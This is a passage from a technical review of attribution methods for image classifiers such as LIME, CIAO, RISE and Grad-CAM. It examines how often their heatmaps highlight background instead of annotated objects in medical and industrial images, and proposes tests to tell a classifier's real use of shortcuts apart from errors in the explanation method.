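The versions of CIAO differ in how they choose the next segment. Lookahead considers several additions ahead, so it can detect segments that matter only together. Another version, UCB, treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Each segment that could come next is one machine, and trying it means extending the region through that segment and measuring the result. UCB tries next the segment *a* with the highest value of

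$$\bar{x}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the segment's average result so far, *n* is the total number of trials, $n_a$ is the number for this segment, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for segments that UCB has rarely tried, so one bad result does not rule a segment out. In theory, this stops the search from staying in a local trap forever.

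CIAO also includes Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of partial regions and repeats four steps:

1. It follows a promising branch.
2. It adds a new segment at the end of that branch.
3. It completes the region at random and measures the score.
4. It updates the averages along the branch.

A variant called graph search merges branches that reach the same region in a different order, so it does not waste trials on duplicates.

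Halmazňa compared these searches using the same classifier, segments and fill. Lookahead had the highest average score, and UCB had the best average rank at almost every region size. Graph search did not outperform the simpler methods, and Halmazňa concludes that complexity alone does not guarantee a better result. He adds that his graph search lacked some standard improvements and was harder to tune. A more complete, better-tuned version may therefore perform better.

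He also compared UCB with LIME on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects:

| Measure | CIAO | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Overlap with the object (IoU) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Highest point on the object | 40 of 99 | 46 of 99 |

The wider search did not noticeably reduce the highlighted background. The overlap scores are nearly equal, and a difference of six photographs in the pointing game could easily be chance. Overlap was also bound to be low because CIAO's region is small. In a standard 224 × 224 image, its 90 small hexagons would cover about 7% of the picture. If the object filled 30%, even a region entirely inside it would score only 0.25.

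The deletion result is harder to interpret because the test needs a ranking of segments, and CIAO returns a region without ranking the segments in it. To get a ranking, Halmazňa ran the search at several sizes, added up the regions and smoothed the result. He points out that this procedure may explain part of the gap. The two methods also differ in more than their search, since CIAO has to return a connected region while LIME can combine separate parts of an object. On small images of lymph-node tissue, LIME did better on both insertion and deletion.

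Some of CIAO's failures show how a search can end in the background. In a photograph of an agaric, a type of mushroom, hiding any single segment of the cap had little effect, so CIAO started outside the mushroom and explored the background. This is the closest match to a local trap in any of these studies. It is the result we would expect if the mushroom's segments were redundant, so that the classifier could still recognize it with one of them hidden. But Halmazňa does not report the score of a region placed on the cap, so the classifier may have responded more to the background.

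In a photograph of a bathing cap, hiding CIAO's region changed the classifier's top label to "jigsaw puzzle". Halmazňa suggests that the classifier had responded to a texture instead of the cap's shape or colour. But flat fills often produce this label, as in the experiments with grey patches. A search for the largest drop in score will favour regions whose filled-in shape resembles a puzzle piece. A wider search is more likely to find such a region because it tries more shapes.

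### Several sufficient sets for one prediction

A wider search may also have no single best set to find. When Halmazňa repeated his randomised searches on the same image, the scores varied by less than 10% in almost all conditions, but the regions varied much more. With 15 segments per region, two runs had an overlap of about 0.5, so they shared about ten segments and each had about five that the other lacked. MOXIE's larger sets for the skin cancer left out some regions that its smaller sets contained. Shitole and colleagues had already found photographs with completely separate sufficient sets.

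When several sets score almost equally well, tiny differences decide which one a search returns. Suppose a set on the object preserves a probability of 0.90 and a set that includes background preserves 0.91. A perfect optimiser would return the second set, and a comparison with the object's outline would count the background as false positives. A greedy search that stopped at the first set would look more accurate despite its lower score. Listing all sets within a small margin of the best score would avoid this arbitrary choice. A region that appears in all of them is more likely to be necessary than one that appears in only one.

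A search can find sets that get a high probability for a class the network did not predict for the complete photograph. Gu and colleagues ran greedy search on 2,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified. The highest probability reached during the search averaged 0.89 when they searched for evidence of the network's wrong answer, and 0.74 when they searched for evidence of the correct class. The correct object was presumably present in most of these photographs, so many of the sets found for the correct class may show real evidence for it. But those sets cannot explain why the network predicted a different class for the complete photograph.

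## Annotated images: how often highlighted regions fall outside the object

Comparisons of search methods mostly measure how a classifier's score responds to a set of regions, not how often the highlighted regions fall outside the object. Measuring that requires images in which someone has outlined the object. A highlighted region outside the outline then counts as a false positive, even if the classifier relied on it.

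### The available counts

Danese and colleagues compared WaFR, their hierarchical search, with LIME, occlusion and two simple controls. The controls were a random map and a blob of weight in the centre of the image. The benchmark uses 100 crops of lymph-node slides from CAMELYON16, a public collection with outlined tumours, and 192 photographs of defective factory parts from the VisA and Real-IAD collections. The tumour classifier had sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.9 at every crop size. LIME divided each image into about 50 regions, and occlusion used 49 squares.

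For these images, the table shows the share of a map's positive weight that lies inside the box around the tumour or defect. Danese and colleagues also joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of the weight lay on the photograph of the class being explained. For whole slides, the table gives the AUROC, which here measures how reliably a map ranks tumour patches above nearby patches without tumour.

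In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan asked two radiologists to score explanations of ten mammograms from 0 (completely different from the radiologist's opinion) to 3 (complete agreement).

| Images | Classifier | Measure | LIME | Occlusion | Random map | Centre blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour crops | ResNet-18 with attention | Weight in the tumour's box | 6.4% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
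| Factory parts, VisA | ResNet-18 | Weight in the defect's box | 5.6% | 23.7% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Factory parts, Real-IAD | ResNet-18 | Weight in the defect's box | 9.3% | 29.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| Grids of four photographs | ResNet-50 and VGG16 | Weight on the right photograph | 62.7% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Whole slides | DSMIL | AUROC, tumour against nearby patches | 0.744 | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.564 |
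| Mammograms | Small convolutional network | Two radiologists' total scores, out of 30 | 4 and 4 | – | – | – |

These measures are too different to average. A share of 6.4% and an AUROC of 0.744 can both describe the same map, and the radiologists scored whole explanations instead of areas.

On the tumour crops, about 94% of LIME's positive weight lay outside the tumour's box. The blob in the centre, which ignores both the image and the classifier, had slightly more of its weight inside the box. LIME's advantage over the random map is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the share inside the box overlap (5.1% to 7.7% for LIME, 3.7% to 5.7% for the random map). The share on tumour tissue is probably lower still, since a box around an irregular tumour also contains healthy tissue.

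LIME did better on the factory parts, where it placed about three times the random map's share of weight inside the defect, but most of its weight still fell outside. On all three sets of images, occlusion placed two to four times as much weight in the right box as LIME did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that LIME highlights background because local methods get trapped, since occlusion tests one region at a time and local traps should therefore harm it more than LIME.

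### Why the shares are so low

A highlight can cover the object and still lie mostly outside its box. Each of LIME's 50 regions covers about 2% of the image. If a defect's box fills 0.5% of the image and lies within one region, LIME can place at most a quarter of its weight inside the box, even if it highlights only that region. The grids of photographs avoid this problem because the target fills a quarter of the image, and LIME placed a much larger share of its weight inside the target there. A similar limit affected the overlap scores in Halmazňa's comparison of CIAO with LIME.

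Danese and colleagues measured how much smaller regions help. WaFR's regression on random masks, which divides the image into 256 patches, placed 18.7% of its positive weight in the defect's box on VisA and 27.2% on Real-IAD. When they added the search for smaller squares and kept the regression's positive values elsewhere, the shares rose to 62.0% and 86.5%. On the tumour crops, the share rose only from 11.7% to 21.7%. No masking method in the benchmark exceeded 24.4% on those crops, so large regions only partly explain why the weight falls outside the box there.

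Large regions also cannot explain the gap between LIME and occlusion, because occlusion's squares are about as large as LIME's regions. Sampling error may explain some of it, because the measure adds up every positive coefficient. Suppose one of LIME's 50 regions covers the tumour and has a coefficient of 0.3, and the other 49 have no effect. With 1,000 masks and the residual spread of 0.2 assumed earlier, about half of the 49 get a positive coefficient by chance. These coefficients average 0.01 and add up to about 0.25, so the tumour's region has only 55% of the positive weight. Occlusion avoids this error because it gives a square with no effect a score of exactly zero.

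The choice of fill seems to matter less in this benchmark. When Danese and colleagues repeated occlusion with WaFR's own fill, which keeps the coarse colours of the hidden area, the share of weight in the box changed by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. They did not repeat LIME with that fill, so the result applies only to occlusion.

The measure is misleading for RISE, which averages the class score over the masks that leave a pixel visible. On VisA, RISE placed only 2.1% of its weight in the defect's box, hardly more than the random map, because it gave almost every pixel a positive value. Yet it ranked defect pixels above nearby ones with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.656 for LIME. When Danese and colleagues kept only the highest 0.1% of pixels, 58.5% of the remaining weight lay in the box.

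This follows from how RISE works. If hiding a pixel has no effect, the mean score with the pixel visible equals the overall mean, which is usually well above zero. RISE therefore gives medium importance to pixels that do not matter, provided that other pixels raise or lower the score. This probably explains why RISE generally gave the background medium importance in the mammography study, although Rafferty and colleagues suspected that irregular breast shapes were the cause. A reader could easily mistake a medium colour on the background for a sign that the classifier used that area.

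### Areas without tissue

The box around the tumour separates it from everything else, so healthy tissue and empty glass both count as background. None of these figures therefore measures how often highlights fall outside the tissue.

The slide experiment leaves out empty areas at several points. Each slide is divided into patches, and a filter discards those without enough tissue before DSMIL, the slide classifier, combines results from the rest. Danese and colleagues restrict WaFR's search to a rectangle around the tissue and skip squares that contain none. The AUROC then compares tumour only with its immediate surroundings. WaFR's high score of 0.949 therefore shows that it can find tumour within tissue, but not whether it would avoid the glass if the search included it.

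LIME reached 0.744 on the slides with 256 masks instead of its usual 1,000. It did better than occlusion there, whereas occlusion did better on the crops. Grad-CAM, which has access to the network's internals, located tumours better than WaFR did.

Rafferty and colleagues also cropped away as much of the black background as they could before training their network. Some of it remained, and they describe cases in which LIME, RISE and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) all ranked background as most important. They do not report how many of their 56 test images this affected.

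The rate of off-tissue highlights would be easy to calculate. A simple brightness threshold separates tissue from a black border in most scans, so researchers could compare the share of a map's top regions that lie outside the tissue with the border's share of the image. The black-border test would show which of these highlights the classifier could not have responded to. The published examples show that off-tissue highlights occur, but without such counts we can't tell whether they occur in one scan out of three or one out of a hundred.

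### Pictures judged by eye

More favourable accounts of LIME in medicine often rely on researchers inspecting images by eye. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2019) compared LIME's maps with pathologists' outlines on small patches from CAMELYON16, the source of the tumour crops above. The researchers examined about 40 patches, described the general pattern, and concluded that the networks followed at least some aspects of expert knowledge.

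They chose their LIME settings more carefully than most. They used 10,000 masks and checked that repeat runs changed the weights by only about 0.0001 to 0.001. The most important weights were around 0.5 to 0.9, so sampling error can explain very little in their maps.

The images were also easier. Each patch was only 96 pixels wide, and the dataset's creators had filtered out patches of empty background. Tumour can fill much of a patch this small, so highlights often overlap it by chance. This may explain why LIME looked convincing on these patches but did barely better than a random map on larger crops from the same collection.

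The pathologist's outlines also contain tissue that does not determine the label. A patch counts as tumour only if its central 32 × 32 pixels, one ninth of its area, contain some tumour. A highlight on tumour outside this centre would still agree with the outline.

On patches that the network classified as normal, all of LIME's weights were close to zero. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues could see this because they used the same colour scale for every patch. The usual display of the top five regions would have hidden it.

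The mammography study's results were less favourable. The first radiologist gave LIME a score of 0 on six of the ten images, and the second on seven. Neither gave a 3 to any method's explanation. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best, but only the first radiologist's scores support this. That radiologist's scores totalled 11 for RISE and 6 for SHAP, while the second's totalled 4 and 7. The study cannot establish which method is best, because it used only ten images and the radiologists' scores differed so much. Both radiologists agree, however, that LIME's explanations were poor.

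In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three networks to recognise lung cancer in CT scans and explained their predictions with LIME, using 1,000 masks. LIME mostly highlighted the lungs when a prediction was correct, but in all the misclassified cases it mostly highlighted areas outside them, such as the chest wall or the image background.

This pattern is based on few scans. The test set was a tenth of 1,190 scans, and the networks were 93.75% to 98.61% accurate, so all three together made about a dozen errors. Poudel and Veksler had no outlines of the lungs and do not report how many highlights fell inside or outside them. They show only one correct prediction per network.

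### When the classifier may use the background

Poudel and Veksler interpret the highlights outside the lungs as a sign that the networks responded to irrelevant features, but the highlights could also result from the networks' mistakes. If a network misses a tumour and classifies the scan as healthy, it may be that no region strongly affected its output. LIME's coefficients would then all be small, and sampling error would determine which regions it highlights. The size of the coefficients would help distinguish these explanations, but Poudel and Veksler do not report it.

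They also found that the networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99 with one another, while their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. They conclude that the networks reached the same diagnosis through different visual reasoning. To support this, they would need to run LIME twice on the same network. The low figures would reflect real differences between the networks if the two runs correlated at 0.9, but mostly sampling error if they correlated at 0.3.

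A study of COVID classifiers gives stronger evidence that networks really use the background. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers*, examined networks trained and tested on 746 CT images from scientific papers, 425 of them for training. The COVID images seemed to contain letters and coloured marks from the papers' figures more often than the other images did. For a VGG16 network, five explanation methods, including LIME, all highlighted the area around a red "D" in the top left corner of one scan. On scans without coloured marks, the same network often seemed to respond to the support the patient lay on.

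Agreement between methods is useful evidence because the methods have different weaknesses. LIME and RISE hide parts of the image, while Grad-CAM uses the network's internal activations and gradients. An artefact of the fill could therefore affect LIME and RISE but would not directly affect Grad-CAM. The watermark experiment with cats and dogs suggests that all five methods could still highlight a conspicuous red letter even if the network had not learned to associate it with COVID.

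The comparison between networks partly answers this objection. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues produced attribution maps of the same scan for two DenseNet networks with the same architecture. The maps highlighted the red letter for one network and the lungs for the other. If the letter's appearance alone had attracted the highlights, the maps should have been similar for both networks.

The two DenseNets had validation accuracies of 89.8% and 90.7%, a difference of one scan out of 118, and both had an accuracy of 80.3% on the test set. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues suggest that a small improvement in accuracy can accompany a drastic change in what a network learns. Because the difference is so small, a more cautious conclusion is that accuracy on this dataset doesn't show whether a network uses the letter.

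LIME divided each scan into only about 15 regions, so the highlighted region contained much more than the letter. The study did not erase the letter and run the classifier again, which would have shown directly whether the prediction depended on it.

Brain scans can contain a less visible shortcut. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset of 3,064 MRI slices with three types of tumour, and cites earlier work showing that the type can be predicted without information from the tumour. The clues include the anatomy visible in a slice and the way the dataset's creators selected representative slices. For example, a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour has to pass through the base of the brain, and a network could learn to recognise that part of the head.

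In such a dataset, a highlight on healthy brain tissue may accurately reflect what the classifier uses. The earlier work shows that a network can use the shortcut, but not that every network trained on the dataset does. Akter and colleagues make the same distinction about their own results.

Rafferty and colleagues took the opposite view of their mammograms. Their network was 96.4% accurate on 56 test images, so they assumed the explanation methods were at fault when background ranked highest. High accuracy cannot support this assumption if the background helps predict the label. They also found that all three methods failed on the same images, usually those with an irregular breast shape. Independent sampling errors would be unlikely to coincide like this. The pattern would appear if the network really responded to the background, or if it responded to the masking that all three methods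 use.

### Tests that separate reliance from method error

Several tests can show whether a classifier uses the background without relying on a heatmap:

- **Classify the background alone.** Hide the object and run the classifier on the rest. If it still identifies the class better than chance, the background may contain evidence that it uses. The shape of the hidden area can give the answer away, so every image should have a hidden area of similar shape and size. Training a new network on backgrounds alone answers a different question, namely whether a shortcut exists in the data.
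- **Crop the background.** Cut away the border or the letters and compare the scores. An unchanged score suggests that the classifier did not need them for this prediction. If the software enlarges the cropped picture to the original size, the object also changes in scale, so the control should enlarge it without removing the area under suspicion.
- **Swap the background.** Keep the object and replace its surroundings with those from another class. For the COVID networks, this could mean adding a red letter to scans of patients without COVID. Adding a grey letter and a red spot separately would show which feature matters.
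- **Retrain without the cue.** Remove the letters from the training images, or make them equally common in both classes, and train again. If accuracy on images with reliable cues falls and the highlight disappears, the old network probably used the cue. Repeating the training several times is necessary because two networks can differ by chance.

A region can fail to affect the score in one test because the classifier has other evidence, as in the examples with redundant regions. But if removing or swapping the region never changes the score, whichever other regions are present, a LIME highlight on it is a false positive with respect to the model.

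Danese and colleagues hid one small patch at a time in 244 ImageNet photographs that had their objects outlined. With a grey fill, 22.4% of background patches changed ResNet-50's score more than the median object patch did. The figure was 18.5% with a blur and 16.2% with a fill that keeps each area's mean colour.

No random masks were involved, so sampling error cannot explain these responses. The grey fill seems to have caused some of them, but most remained with the other fills. Background patches therefore often have a larger effect on this network than a typical part of the object. The background as a whole may not matter more, however, because redundant evidence within an object can lower the median for object patches.

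In Danese and colleagues' artificial scenes, by contrast, the highlights were wrong about the model. Each scene contained a checkerboard target among squares with other patterns, and the network had to detect the target. The researchers kept only scenes that the network classified correctly both with and without the target, with a clear difference between the two scores, so the target decided the prediction.

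With roughly 200 masks per image, LIME's highest-scoring point missed the target in 51% to 65% of scenes, depending on the image size. The network's reliance on other patterns cannot explain these misses. Some are less serious because every pixel in a LIME region has the same value and the test picks one at random, so the chosen pixel can land beside a small target even if LIME ranks the right region first.

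Danese and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the factory parts, replacing pixels with grey, and the result again suggests method error. LIME scored 1.130 on Real-IAD, worse than the random map's 0.927. A value above 1 means that hiding the pixels raised the defect score above its original level, on average over the test. If the classifier had relied on the areas LIME ranked highest, hiding them should have lowered the score.

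But this test is unusually sensitive to the first few pixels removed. It starts by removing tiny fractions of the image and gives each doubling of the removed area equal weight. More than two thirds of the result therefore depends on pixels within LIME's top region, which are removed in an arbitrary order. The grey pixels may also have resembled a defect. On VisA, LIME scored 0.916 and the random map 0.956, a difference well within the uncertainty.

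### Overlap and deletion can disagree

When a map misses the object, a single deletion test is not enough to check whether the classifier used the highlighted area, as a study of colonoscopy images shows. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) trained networks to recognise polyps, which are growths on the lining of the bowel. They then compared five activation maps, heatmaps built from a network's internal activations, on 1,000 images with outlined polyps. They did not test LIME or any other masking method.

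For each map, they recorded whether the highest point lay outside the polyp and how much the top 20% of pixels overlapped the polyp. They then replaced those pixels with a uniform colour and measured the drop in the logit for "polyp" (negative if the logit rose). As controls, they used a random map and a centred blob, and also deleted a random 20% of the pixels.

| Map | Highest point outside, 172 images with high scores | Highest point outside, all images | Overlap (IoU), all images | Drop in logit, all images |
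|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 76.4% | 0.126 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 79.6% | 0.130 | −0.370 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 72.2% | 0.134 | −0.600 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 40.2% | 0.219 | 0.321 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 45.4% | 0.269 | −0.192 |
| Centred blob | 47.1% | 51.9% | 0.253 | – |
| Random | 82.6% | 83.2% | 0.083 | 0.562 |

Eigen-CAM had the best overlap with the polyps, but deleting the pixels it ranked highest raised the logit on average. HiResCAM overlapped less and was the only map for which this deletion lowered the logit. The two measures would therefore lead to different choices of map for the same network and images.

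Deleting random pixels lowered the logit more than deleting the pixels chosen by any map. This was also true for the 172 images that the network scored highly, where the logit fell by 1.906 for random pixels and by 0.518 to 1.687 for the maps. Scattered changes probably disturb texture across the whole picture, which can affect a network more than losing one connected area. A drop in score is therefore weak evidence that a map found the right region, unless the test includes a random control of the same shape and size.

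The training data may explain why deleting a polyp could raise the score. Most of the positive images showed polyps that doctors had lifted and stained with dye before removal. In the test set, 149 of the 155 positive images showed such polyps. The network recognised 98% of these but only two of the six ordinary polyps, so it may have learned to look for dye. If so, the polyps in the 1,000 outlined images, which were all ordinary, would provide little evidence for its "polyp" class.

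The network's mistakes support this suspicion even without a heatmap. All 18 of its false alarms came from the 147 images of dyed wounds left by polyp removal, and none from the other 630 negative images. This is good evidence that something about these images caused the errors, although Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco caution that the feature responsible cannot be identified from the data. Sorting errors by type of image is an easy first check for shortcuts, and the COVID and lung-cancer studies could have included it.

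The frequencies also depended heavily on the network. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco trained three architectures three times each and tested all nine networks on the same 172 images. The share of images in which Grad-CAM's highest point lay outside the polyp ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% across the networks. This is another reason not to treat LIME's 6.4% on the tumour crops as a general property of LIME.

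### Better localisation is not better faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the classifier relies on. Akter and colleagues argue that researchers should not infer faithfulness from localisation, meaning how well a map matches an annotated object. They tested the distinction on the brain-tumour slices with contrastive Grad-CAM consistency (CGC), which changes how a network is trained:

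1. The network processes an image and a transformed version, for example a mirror image, and Grad-CAM makes a map of each.
2. The training rewards the network if the second map matches the transformed first map.
3. It also penalises the network if the first map, once transformed, resembles the maps of other images in the batch.

The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGC}}.$$

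CGC does not use the tumour outlines. Akter and colleagues compared CGC with ordinary training on five splits of the data, keeping all slices from each patient in the same part of a split.

| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest point on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of weight on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
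| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation measures improved clearly, but the faithfulness tests gave mixed results. The insertion score improved, the deletion score got worse, and a third test, which removes whole regions in order, showed no change. The differences in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between splits.

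Akter and colleagues conclude only that better localisation did not consistently improve faithfulness. The experiment cannot show that faithfulness stayed the same, because CGC changes the network as well as its maps. A network trained with CGC might rely more on the tumour, so its maps should move towards it. The network might also react differently to masked images, which would change the insertion and deletion scores even if the maps were equally faithful.

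With ordinary training, the network identified 94.9% of the pituitary tumour slices correctly, but Grad-CAM's highest point lay on the tumour in only 7.1% of them. With CGC, the figures were 94.3% and 12.7%. The network may have identified the slices from the surrounding anatomy, or it may have used the tumour and Grad-CAM failed to show this. Running the network on the same slices with the tumour replaced by plausible tissue would help to decide between these explanations.

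The same caution applies to corrections that use anatomical outlines, such as the brain outline that Pasvantis and Protopapadakis applied to LIME's maps. Erasing every highlight outside the radiologist's outline of the tumour would produce perfect localisation without changing what the network relies on.
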